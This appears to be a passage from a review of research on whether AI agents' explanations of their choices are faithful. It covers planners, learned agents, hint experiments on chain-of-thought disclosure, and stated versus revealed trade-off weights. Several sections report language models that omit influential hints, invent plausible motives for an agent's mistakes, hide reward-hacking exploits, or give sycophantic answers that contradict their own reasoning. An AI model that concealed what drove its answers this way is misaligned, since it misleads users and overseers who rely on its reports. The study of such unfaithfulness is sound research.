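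Across the 297 answers, the odds of a correct judgement were about 3.8 times higher with explanations (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). Odds are not probabilities, so this doesn't mean that people were right 3.8 times as often. The fitted model implies roughly the following chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

| | Robot shares the person's priorities | Robot has different priorities |
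|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68% | 44% |
| With explanations | 89% | 75% |

Without explanations, people facing a robot with different priorities answered less accurately than chance. They were just as confident in those answers as in their other answers (p = 0.89). Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

The result is good evidence that the explanations help people spot a plan they wouldn't want, but weaker evidence that people understood the robot's trade-off. The explanations showed extra plans and their figures, so a participant could use the dollar amounts to work out what each plan cost and notice that one was cheaper, even without the "not worth it" sentence. Participants didn't have to say how the robot weighed time against collisions.

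### What a true sentence can leave out

The explanation depends on how large an improvement the planner's designers demand in the second search. Suppose the robot counts a collision as 20 minutes and all of the following plans are equally intrusive.

| Plan | Travel time (minutes) | Expected collisions | Cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 15 | 0.40 | 23 |
| Alternative if the target is half a minute faster | 14.1 | 0.45 | 23.1 |
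| Alternative if the target is four minutes faster | 10 | 0.80 | 26 |

With the larger target, the robot reports that it gave up five minutes to halve its expected collisions, which sounds like a firm preference for safety. With the smaller target, the reader learns that the choice was nearly a tie. Both reports are true, but the near-tie gives a tighter bound on the exchange rate: a collision counts for at least 18 minutes, compared with at least 12.5 from the larger target. Sukkerd and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that alternatives too similar to the chosen plan won't help users see the trade-off. They suggest letting the search miss the target at a penalty, but leave open how to set the target.

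As with reward bars, a factor that the designers left out, such as noise, can't appear in any explanation.

The weighted sum may also be a poor description of what the designers want. Suppose the only options are a fast plan (10 minutes, 1 expected collision), a careful plan (20 minutes, none) and a middle plan (16 minutes, 0.5). A designer might well like the middle plan best. But it beats the fast plan only if a collision counts for more than 12 minutes, and the careful plan only if a collision counts for less than 8. No weight meets both conditions, so the planner will never choose the middle plan. The robot would still explain its choice faithfully, but in terms of weights that can't express the designer's aim. The second search helps because it uses requirements as well as weights, so it can show the designer the middle plan as a rejected alternative.

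### Alternatives that the user proposes

Another way to choose the alternative is to let the user ask for it. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) first studied what people want to know about a plan. Fifteen people watched three plans and asked 168 questions, 157 of them "why" questions. About 90% of the 168 were about why the plan did one thing rather than another. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why the plan included a particular action.

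Their system turns such a question into a restriction on the planning problem, such as requiring the plan to leave out an action or perform it later. The same planner solves the restricted problem, a separate program checks the result against the original problem, and the user sees the two plans side by side. The user can then add more restrictions. In their warehouse example, a robot called Tom prepares a shelf well before its partner Jerry brings the pallet. A user asks why Tom doesn't do this at least eight minutes later. In the new plan, Tom waits and is still blocking the shelf when Jerry needs it, so the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later.

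Krarup and colleagues also tested 840 automatically generated restrictions on standard planning problems. The planner failed to solve 86 of the restricted problems in the time allowed. The median extra wait was under four seconds for each of the problems tested. Surprisingly, many restrictions on the harder problems led to better plans than the original. The largest improvement cut about a third off a plan's total duration, although the restrictions didn't target any known weakness.

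When a planner returns a plan that isn't the best, an alternative may score better by the planner's own measure. If Sukkerd's template is filled in with that alternative, the claim that the alternative wasn't worth it is false. Solving again can expose the error, but only if the software compares the two plans' costs before it writes the explanation.

Users who propose alternatives must share a vocabulary with the planner, so they cannot ask directly about a feature its model has no term for. The planner may also satisfy a request to include an action by performing it and immediately undoing it, which makes the user's idea look worse than it is. Krarup and colleagues leave this problem to future work. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends the approach to systems in which quantities change continuously, and it repeats the re-planning to search for an alternative that can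 compete with the original plan.

Naming an alternative in the question also shortens the answer. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies belief-desire-intention agents, which choose among ready-made plans using explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent has fetched its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. Asked why, it lists six reasons, including that a colleague was out of her office. Asked why it didn't borrow a colleague's card instead, it gives two reasons, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. This answer shows that the agent preferred its own card but not how strongly, so readers can't infer an exchange rate from it.

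Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive answers and trusted the system more. However, giving explanations had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. Sukkerd and colleagues, by contrast, measured a large gain, but their participants had a different task. They had to find out whether a better plan existed, and the explanation gave them candidates.

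### Counterfactual states for learned agents

Many learned agents have no explicit planning problem that software could solve again. Researchers often keep such an agent fixed and look for a similar situation, called a counterfactual state, in which it would act differently.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *GANterfactual-RL* with an agent playing Pacman. The agent doesn't take the shortest path to a pill, perhaps because it is avoiding a ghost or perhaps because it hasn't recognised the path. It does take the path when the ghost is edited out of the picture, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost. To make such pictures, they trained an image generator on screens sorted by the action the agent takes in them. The generator learns to turn a screen where the agent goes left into one where it goes right, while changing as little as possible.

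These pictures can be wrong. When the researchers fed them back to the agents, the agents took the intended action in only 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent. With an earlier method, they did so in 17% to 28%. A user who trusted every picture would often expect a change of behaviour that doesn't occur, but anyone with access to the agent can check each picture by running the agent on it.

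The new pictures still helped participants somewhat in identifying what each of three Pacman agents prioritized. They averaged 1.65 correct out of 3 with the new pictures and 0.8 without any. The pictures didn't improve their choice of which agent should play for them, whether the goal was to score points or to survive. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice also takes knowledge of the game, such as the fact that surviving a long time doesn't necessarily earn the most points.

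An edited picture can also show a state the agent could never reach. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) avoids this by searching through sequences of actions that start from the current state. It favours sequences that are short, that the agent is likely to follow, and that reliably end in a state where the agent takes the action in question. It discards any state where the agent doesn't take that action, a check that many of the generated pictures failed. In two small grid games, it found explanations for 75% and 81% of requests, and many of the failures involved actions that a well-trained agent would never take.

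The user study of RACCER directly tested whether people could recognize trade-offs, using one agent that took longer routes to keep its costs down and another that paid to chop through walls and finish sooner. People who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agents' moves correctly 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for people who saw explanations from GANterfactual-RL (p = 0.0185). They were then asked which agent they would use to save money and which to save time. The RACCER group was right 53.2% of the time and the other group 58.6%, where guessing would give 50%, and the difference between the groups was not significant. People could therefore predict most of the agents' moves without recognizing which agent favored saving time and which favored saving money.

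The same researchers later looked at failures. The method that Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, describe takes a sequence of actions that ended badly, such as a car crash in a driving simulator, and finds similar sequences that would have avoided it. It found at least one for 89% of 247 crashes. Sixty non-experts then studied examples of crashes. Half saw which action to change and what to do instead, and the others saw only which action to change. On new crashes without explanations, the results were almost the same:

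| | Saw the alternative actions | Saw only which action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the action to change | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Found a correction that avoided the crash | 17.0% | 18.5% |

The full counterfactuals made people more confident in their understanding (p = 0.034) but didn't improve their performance. People also rated them as more useful. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind helped.

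The results on trade-offs may be weak because a counterfactual state doesn't include amounts. It shows that the agent would have acted differently without the wall or the ghost, but the user has to work out from several such cases what the agent was giving up and how much loss it would accept. Sukkerd's template prints the gains and losses. No study has compared the two approaches on the same task, so this explanation is still a guess.

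### When a language model writes the explanation

A template can only report what the software puts into it. A language model writes more naturally and can answer follow-up questions, so developers have begun to use one to explain the decisions of other kinds of agent. But the model can add reasons that are not in the agent's numbers.

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) audited this arrangement. The agent in the study tracks electricity demand in Germany and raises or lowers generation. At each step, an older language model (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or a Gemini model) received the agent's estimate of demand, the latest reading, the forecast and the action, and wrote one sentence explaining the action.

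In one test, the researchers fed the agent readings that were 600 megawatts off for ten steps. Its estimate of demand drifted by up to 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations from that period questioned the readings or suggested a check. They were faithful on this point because they accurately described the agent's mistaken belief, but a template would have done that too. The drift was not much larger than the agent's usual error of about 403 megawatts, and the researchers tried only one size of reading error. Without a simple statistical alarm for comparison, it is unclear whether the models should have caught the fault.

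The other test, which bears more directly on faithfulness, used steps at which the agent moved generation in the wrong direction although its own planner rated an opposite action as better. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini in 19 of 20. The figures in the explanations were correct, but the models presented the mistakes as caution about costs, smoothing of demand or following the forecast. The models never received the scores the agent uses to rank its options, so their explanations, like the stranger's in the delivery example, were sensible but could not be based on why the agent had acted.

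Raval and colleagues treat the 80% to 95% rates as upper bounds because of how the prompt was worded. It asked why the agent chose the action, which assumes there was a good reason, and told the models to focus on practical implications and not the mathematics. Raval and colleagues also did not record how they selected the 20 cases, and they wrote down their formal definition of a wrong action only after running the test. That definition fits awkwardly with their account of the agent, which is supposed to take whichever action its planner rates best.

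One proposal is to make the model compare the chosen action with the next-best one and state the trade-off, but its proponents have not tested it. The prompt would also have to include both actions' scores, because otherwise the model would have to guess about two actions instead of one.

*TalkToAgent* has a design closer to this. It explains a learned controller that keeps the water in a set of connected tanks at the right levels. One language model interprets the user's question and picks a tool, such as a breakdown of expected reward or a simulation of a different strategy. If a user asks why the controller doesn't just switch the pumps on and off, a second model writes code for that strategy, and other models check it and help fix errors. A language model describes the results only after the software has run the simulation. In one case, the user asked for the opposite behaviour to remove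 a temporary dip in one tank. The simulation showed that the dip disappeared but a similar problem in another tank got worse, and the explanation reported this trade-off.

With GPT-4.1, the system matched about 97% of 90 test questions to the right tool. The researchers judged the written explanations only by inspecting examples, on this one task, and the 97% figure does not measure how often the text misdescribes a result. Readers can at least check the text against the plots and simulated numbers that come with it, which they could not do for the invented motives in the grid audit.

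The simulation still doesn't show why the controller chose its pump voltages. The controller is an actor-critic agent, so it picks them without running the user's alternative or comparing its score. The comparison shows how the other strategy would have performed. In Sukkerd's planner, comparing the plans' costs also explains the choice, because the planner picks the plan with the lowest cost.

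## Changing one factor at a time to test a stated reason

In a counterfactual test, the tester runs the model again with one factor changed and everything else the same, then checks whether the decision changes in the way the explanation implies. This can be done with a language model that picks a delivery route, even though the model keeps no list of plan costs for the tester to compare. The tester only needs to send inputs and read outputs, so the test also works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

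Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat this as a question of consistency between what a model writes about its behaviour and what it does across a set of inputs. A simple score is 0 if the two agree and −1 if they conflict. Each output can look fine by itself, so reading one answer at a time won't reveal the conflict.

### Two tests for the delivery agent

The delivery agent took route A (40 minutes, 1% risk) over route B (30 minutes, 3% risk) and reported, "I accepted a delay to cut the risk." One test removes the stated cause by giving both routes a 1% risk. The report implies that the agent will then take B. (Deleting an attribute altogether, as Freedman and Toni did in their study of stated weights, is a bigger change, because the agent may guess at what is missing.)

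The other test changes something the report leaves out. The tester restores the original risks and lists B first. The report doesn't mention listing order, so it implies that the agent will still take A.

| Agent | Original case, A listed first | Equal risks, A listed first | Original risks, B listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of 8 minutes per point, ignores order | A | B | A |
| Always takes the first route listed | A | A | B |
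| Rate of 4, but treats the first route listed as 5 minutes shorter | A | B | B |

The agent in the bottom row would pass a test that only equalised the risks. Its rate of 4 is below the break-even rate of 5, so if order had no effect it would choose B, which has a total of 42 against 44 for A. It chose A only because A came first, which lowered A's total to 39. Equalising the risks lowers B's total to 34, so the agent switches to B, as its report would lead us to expect. Swapping the order shows that the agent would not accept a ten-minute delay for this reduction in risk.

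Language models choose with some randomness, so a tester runs each version many times and compares how often the model makes each choice. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 this way on a choice between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different personal strengths. Across 100 trials, the model preferred the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited traits, skills and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

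Both kinds of test cover only the factors a tester thinks to change. They also don't determine the exchange rate, since agents with rates of 8 and 12 would give the same answers in all three columns.

### Planting a hint

A tester who swaps a real feature doesn't know beforehand whether it matters. Many researchers therefore plant a hint that is likely to matter and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in their 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young recounts, they added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. The features shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them.

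Later work turned to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these models mention such cues significantly more often than other models, even after allowing for false positives. But the rates can still be low. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 six kinds of hint. By Young's account, when a hint had influenced the model, Claude acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models that had learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

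Young's own experiment on 12 models with public weights follows the same design:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option chosen at random.
3. The hint counts as influential only if the model changes its answer to that option.
4. For the influenced cases, a classifier decides whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

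The 498 questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the models as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference (R² = 0.07). The runs date from February and March 2026, so they don't cover the newest models.

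DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model in the meantime, and a classifier that counted more as an acknowledgement. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hint and the classifier as well as the model.

Of the six hints, the one most similar to the delivery agent's listing order moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It had the weakest effect, influencing only 186 cases. Young left it out of the comparison because it adds no text for a classifier to detect.

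*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower rate. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, mentioned a hint unprompted in 20.7% of trials. But this figure includes trials where the model ignored the hint. Even the most persuasive hints, which cited a user's opinion, led models to the wrong answer only 45.5% of the time. A faithful explanation need not mention a hint that had no influence, so the 20.7% isn't comparable to Young's rates.

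Mehta also tried to raise the disclosure rate. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning did not change it significantly (21.8%, p = 0.38). Telling them to look for hints and report them raised it to 100%, but the models also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. Some of these apparent reports may be artefacts, because the keyword list included "hint" and "notice" and, as described, would count a sentence saying that the model noticed no hint.

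When Mehta asked models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the hint was still in the conversation when Mehta asked, so a model could have found it then even if it had not noticed it while answering the original question.

Hint experiments measure whether a model's explanation omits a decisive influence, but not how much weight the model gave each factor it acknowledged. Nearly every explanation of a trade-off mentions both attributes, so a delivery agent that writes "I weighed the delay against the risk" would pass such a test regardless of how much delay it accepts for a given reduction in risk.

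Even a hint with a weak influence can also change a model's answer if the model is almost evenly split between two options, just as list position can change the choice of an agent with a rate near 5. Failing to mention the hint is then a real omission, but a less serious one than the word "unfaithful" suggests.

### What counts as a mention

The classifier matters more than one might expect. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases without a keyword match raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case by whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, which gave 69.7%. The gap was largest for hints that apply social pressure:

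| What the hint claims | Keywords plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Tags in the question list this answer as correct | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |

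For the professor hint, only the keywords and panel found an acknowledgement in 883 cases, and only Claude did in 2. Most of these disagreements involve reasoning that mentions the professor without clearly relying on the professor's view. The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the keywords and panel (98.9%) and seventh with Claude (68.3%).

Young doesn't treat any of the classifiers as correct, and the study has no human labels to check them against. For a stated trade-off, the better standard is whether the agent says it relied on a factor, not just whether it mentions the factor. A delivery agent could note that A is listed first and then argue entirely from risk. A keyword search would count that as disclosing the effect of listing order, but a reader would conclude that order played no part.

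The result also depends on which text the classifier reads, since the reasoning mentions hints far more often than the answer does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two texts in 10,506 cases where the model gave the hinted answer. Keywords for the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B didn't mention the hint in any of its 819 answers. The keywords include common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which could appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning, so the true gap may be smaller.

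### Omission and incompleteness

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects to calling an explanation unfaithful just because it leaves out a hint. Any short text omits most of what happens inside a model, so the explanation may be accurate but incomplete. If so, they argue, a model that writes many explanations should mention the hint in some of them.

They drew 128 responses per question from each of three small models. If *n* responses switch to the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* such responses mentions it is

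faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over questions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For a hint from a professor, Google's gemma-3-4b-it came close to 0.9 with 16 responses, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. When tags or black squares marked the answer, extra responses made little difference.

The 0.9 is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its responses to each question would reach 0.89 with 16 attempts, and the delivery agent's customer reads only one explanation. The measure is more useful for separating hints that a model sometimes mentions from hints it almost never mentions. Only explanations that omit the first kind can fairly be called "incomplete".

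They also argue that an unmentioned hint can work through the written reasoning. Seeing A at the top of the list might lead an agent to write about lost parcels, which might then lead it to choose A. In many of their settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in over 20% of the cases that the hint test had labelled unfaithful, so the reasoning did affect some of those answers. Even so, the explanation about lost parcels would mislead a customer, who would wrongly expect the agent to choose A whatever the order of the list.

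A more basic worry is that planted hints are unnatural and may change how a model reasons. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, using a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 100 moral dilemmas. They restarted the model many times from each step of its reasoning to see which steps changed the chance of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Without a hint, 58% of responses had at least one such step, compared with 15% when the prompt suggested an answer. With the hint, the model had mostly settled on an answer before it wrote anything. A low disclosure rate in a hint experiment may therefore be weak evidence about cases where the model has to work out the answer.

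Testing the delivery agent avoids some of this, because risks and listing orders already vary between deliveries. A tester could still create an odd case, such as a 300-mile route that takes five minutes.

### Measuring the size of each effect

Under the hint test's yes-or-no rule, a hint that raises the probability of an answer from 49% to 51% counts as influential, but one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out this flaw in an older test, which inserts a word into a question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. A model can also get a perfect score on the older test by repeating the whole question as its explanation, since the explanation will then always include the inserted word.

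Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) measures how far each insertion shifts the model's answer probabilities from P to Q, using the total variation distance:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|.

If swapping the routes' order lowers the delivery agent's chance of choosing A from 90% to 60%, the distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The test score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance I and mention M, which is 1 if the explanation includes the inserted word and 0 otherwise:

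CCT = Σ_i (I_i − Ī)(M_i − M̄) / √[Σ_i (I_i − Ī)² × Σ_i (M_i − M̄)²].

Ī and M̄ are averages. The score is high only if a model mentions the words that matter and leaves out those that don't.

Llama 2 70B scored 0.411 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.083 on common-sense questions with five options. The older test gave the opposite ranking, because decisive words were missing from 29.3% of explanations in the first set and 24.1% in the second. The common-sense explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they often included the decisive words along with other words.

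The insertions were random adjectives and adverbs. Siegel and colleagues kept only the 20% that another model rated most sensible, but some of the resulting sentences were still strange. In one, the horses pulling a carriage become "joyous". A strange word might both change a model's answer and get mentioned in its explanation, which would make the model's explanations look more faithful than they are about ordinary facts.

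Matton and colleagues change whole concepts instead, such as a patient's symptoms or two people's relative wealth. A language model (GPT-4o) lists the concepts in a question and writes versions with one concept changed or removed, and the model under test answers each version 50 times. For a question *x* and a concept *C*, they define two quantities:

- The causal effect is CE(x, C) = the average of D_KL(P(Y | x′) ‖ P(Y | x)) over the changed questions x′, where Y is the model's answer. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the change makes no difference to the answer probabilities and grows as they move apart.
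- The explanation-implied effect, EE(x, C), is the share of explanations, for the original and changed questions, that imply *C* influenced the answer.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question. On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. With so few questions, the ranking is uncertain. For example, GPT-4o's 90% interval on the bias questions runs from 0.24 to 0.86.

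Comparing individual concepts is more informative than comparing the totals. In one medical question, a young woman collapses at cheerleading practice and then refuses fluids and food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

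These scores are closer to a test of trade-offs than hint experiments are, because they compare several factors in the same decision. But CE has no direction, so an agent that sought out risk could score the same as one that avoided it. CE also doesn't give a rate per unit. It could show that a two-point change in risk affects the delivery agent more than a ten-minute change in time does, but not how many minutes the agent would give up for one point of risk. EE measures how often the agent's explanations cite a factor, not how important the agent says it was. If the agent always cites both risk and time, both factors get the same EE, even if the agent adds that risk mattered far more.

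### Predicting new decisions from an explanation

Another approach is to give the explanation to a reader and see whether it helps them predict what the model will do in other cases. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had language models write new questions related to each explanation, and people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. If C* is the set of questions for which it implied an answer, then

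precision = (number of questions in C* where the model gives the implied answer) / (number of questions in C*).

They also measured generality, which is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in C*. An explanation that covers a wide range of cases scores high.

In one example, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. On yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, GPT-4's precision was 83.9% when it explained after answering and 81.1% when it reasoned first. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012), so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more predictive.

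A precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because the reader might have guessed many of the answers without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures this contribution by having a predictor make two forecasts. The predictor makes the first after seeing the original question, the model's answer and the new question, and the second after also seeing the explanation. The explanation's contribution is how much the second forecast improves on the first.

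An explanation can improve predictions of an agent's decisions and still be incomplete. Suppose a company's software always lists the safest route first, and the agent always takes the first route. The explanation "I choose the safest route" would predict every decision correctly until someone changed the listing order. Testers can tell the two rules apart only if some of the new cases don't list the safest route first.

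A stated rate such as "eight minutes per point" has the advantage that readers don't need to interpret it. Readers of the general-knowledge explanations had to fill gaps with common sense, so some wrong predictions may have come from their assumptions rather than from a false explanation.

### Training on the test

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use such predictions as a training signal. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the same question without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer from the cued version and predicts the other answer. The reasoning scores

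F = 1 if g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c, and 0 otherwise,

where *g* is the simulator, x_o, r_o and y_o are the original question, reasoning and answer, and x_c and y_c are the changed question and the model's answer to it. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator predict correctly. Training then makes the successful texts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

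A model could learn to blame the cue every time, so Hase and Potts measure success with the G-mean:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate)).

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects, and the false positive rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags. The G-mean, which combines the two, is zero if the simulator flags every answer. Training gpt-oss-120b raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with a false positive rate below 3%. Training also improved results on kinds of cue that were not in the training data. For Qwen3-235B, training beat the best prompt by 25 points, even though one of the prompts described the test itself.

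The training changed what the model disclosed, but wasn't meant to stop it from following cues. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's donut and adds that the answer is probably no. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion but gave other reasons for answering no, and didn't disclose that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it reasoned that the answer should be yes, wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's perspective, and answered no.

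Gains were much smaller for ordinary changes to a question, such as asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four sets the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning texts. Neither training on cues nor training on these questions carried over to the other. A model trained to report a professor's influence on its answer may therefore be no better at explaining how it weighs time against risk.

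Training also did little for cues against an option, such as a fake code comment marking an answer as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. The delivery agent's stated reason, B's higher risk, is also evidence against an option. The parallel is loose, because a risk figure is a normal part of the decision and a fake comment isn't, but it gives some reason to test an agent's explanations for rejecting an option separately from its explanations for choosing one.

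## Comparing stated weights with weights estimated from many choices

Changing one factor at a time can show whether it affected the delivery agent's choice, but not how much added risk the agent accepts to save a minute. To find that exchange rate, a tester can offer the agent many pairs of routes with different times and risks, and estimate from its choices how much weight it gives each minute and each point of risk. Economists call these estimates revealed weights. The tester can then compare them with the agent's stated priorities.

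### From choices to an exchange rate

In a randomised choice experiment, also called a conjoint experiment, the tester draws each option's attributes randomly and independently. In real deliveries, by contrast, slower routes may nearly always be safer, so nobody can tell whether the agent responded to speed or safety. The tester also randomises the listing order.

The usual tool for analysing the choices is a logistic choice model. If *p* is the probability that the agent takes route A, the model for two routes is

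log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b_time × (A's minutes − B's minutes) + b_risk × (A's risk − B's risk).

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A, which are zero when the agent is equally likely to take either route. Software finds the values of *b* that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose it finds weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.8 per percentage point of risk, with b₀ at zero. Route A is ten minutes slower, which contributes −1.0, and two points safer, which contributes +1.6. The log-odds are 0.6, which corresponds to about a 65% chance that the agent takes A. The exchange rate is the ratio of the weights, 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 minutes per point.

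A tester couldn't work this out from one pair of routes, however many times the agent chose between them. The first two agents below make the same choices on the original pair even though their rates differ, and a tester can tell them apart only by using a pair with a longer delay.

| Weight per minute | Weight per point | Minutes per point | Takes A if it is 10 minutes slower, 2 points safer | Takes A if it is 20 minutes slower, 2 points safer |
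|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.8 | 8 | 65% | 40% |
| −0.2 | −1.3 | 6.5 | 65% | 20% |
| −0.2 | −1.6 | 8 | 77% | 31% |

The third agent has the same exchange rate as the first but chooses more consistently. The size of the weights therefore reflects both how much the agent cares and how predictable it is, while their ratio reflects only the trade-off.

The constant b₀ can account for listing order. If the tester codes it as a bonus for the route listed first and the estimate is 0.3, being listed first affects this agent's choice as much as being three minutes faster. With more than two options, each option has a score, and its probability of being chosen is proportional to *e* raised to that score. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* fitted this version to choices among eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.22 to a product's score, making it about 3.4 times as likely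 to be chosen as an identical product in the bottom row.

### Does the named attribute match the estimated one?

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) used a choice model to check what language models say mattered most in their decisions. Each problem offered two options with four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. Each option was better on at least one attribute, so every problem contained a trade-off. The problems covered three themes: drugs, public policies and software. In the drugs theme, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the language model had to pick the drug that would benefit patients most over five years.

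Freedman and Toni tested four model families, each with and without extended thinking, and fitted a separate choice model for every theme and setting. They used 400 problems to fit the choice model and 100 to test it. Each problem appeared in four arrangements that varied the order of the attributes and swapped the two options, and the AI models answered each arrangement three times. Each answer was a single line, such as "A. Safety", giving the choice and the most important attribute.

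For each test problem, the choice model predicts an option and gives every attribute a contribution, its weight times the difference between the options. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted option is the estimated driver. Across all themes and settings, the predictions matched 80.4% of the language models' choices. A rule that weights all attributes equally managed 69.2%. But the attribute the language model named matched the estimated driver only 61.0% of the time. Averaged over the three themes, the results were:

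| Model | Choices predicted, without thinking | Choices predicted, with thinking | Named attribute matched, without thinking | Named attribute matched, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87% | 86% | 70% | 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 83% | 80% | 48% | 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83% | 82% | 60% | 69% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77% | 65% | 56% | 44% |

Thinking improved the match between stated and estimated weights in every theme for three of the families. Ministral is the exception, but its "thinking" setting is a separately trained version of the model, and its choices were also the hardest to predict.

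The 61.0% figure somewhat understates the accuracy of the reports. Freedman and Toni define the driver by the option the choice model predicts, rather than the one the language model chose. These options differ in roughly 20% of cases, and in those cases the driver favours the option the language model rejected. A language model that sensibly names an advantage of its own choice can't match the driver there, so it could match in at most about 80% of all cases.

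However, guessing would also score well. If the attribute levels were drawn evenly, the chosen option is better on only one or two of the four attributes in most problems. Someone who saw the options and the choice could often name the attribute that drove it by picking one of those advantages at random.

Disagreements were also more common when no attribute clearly led. Freedman and Toni sorted the answers by the gap between the largest and second-largest contributions to the option the model chose. In the quarter with the smallest gaps, the attribute the model named differed from the one that contributed most 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the largest gaps. If safety contributes 1.6 and efficacy 1.5, naming efficacy is hardly a false report. Disagreements in the quarter with the largest gaps are harder to excuse, because one attribute contributed clearly more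 than the others.

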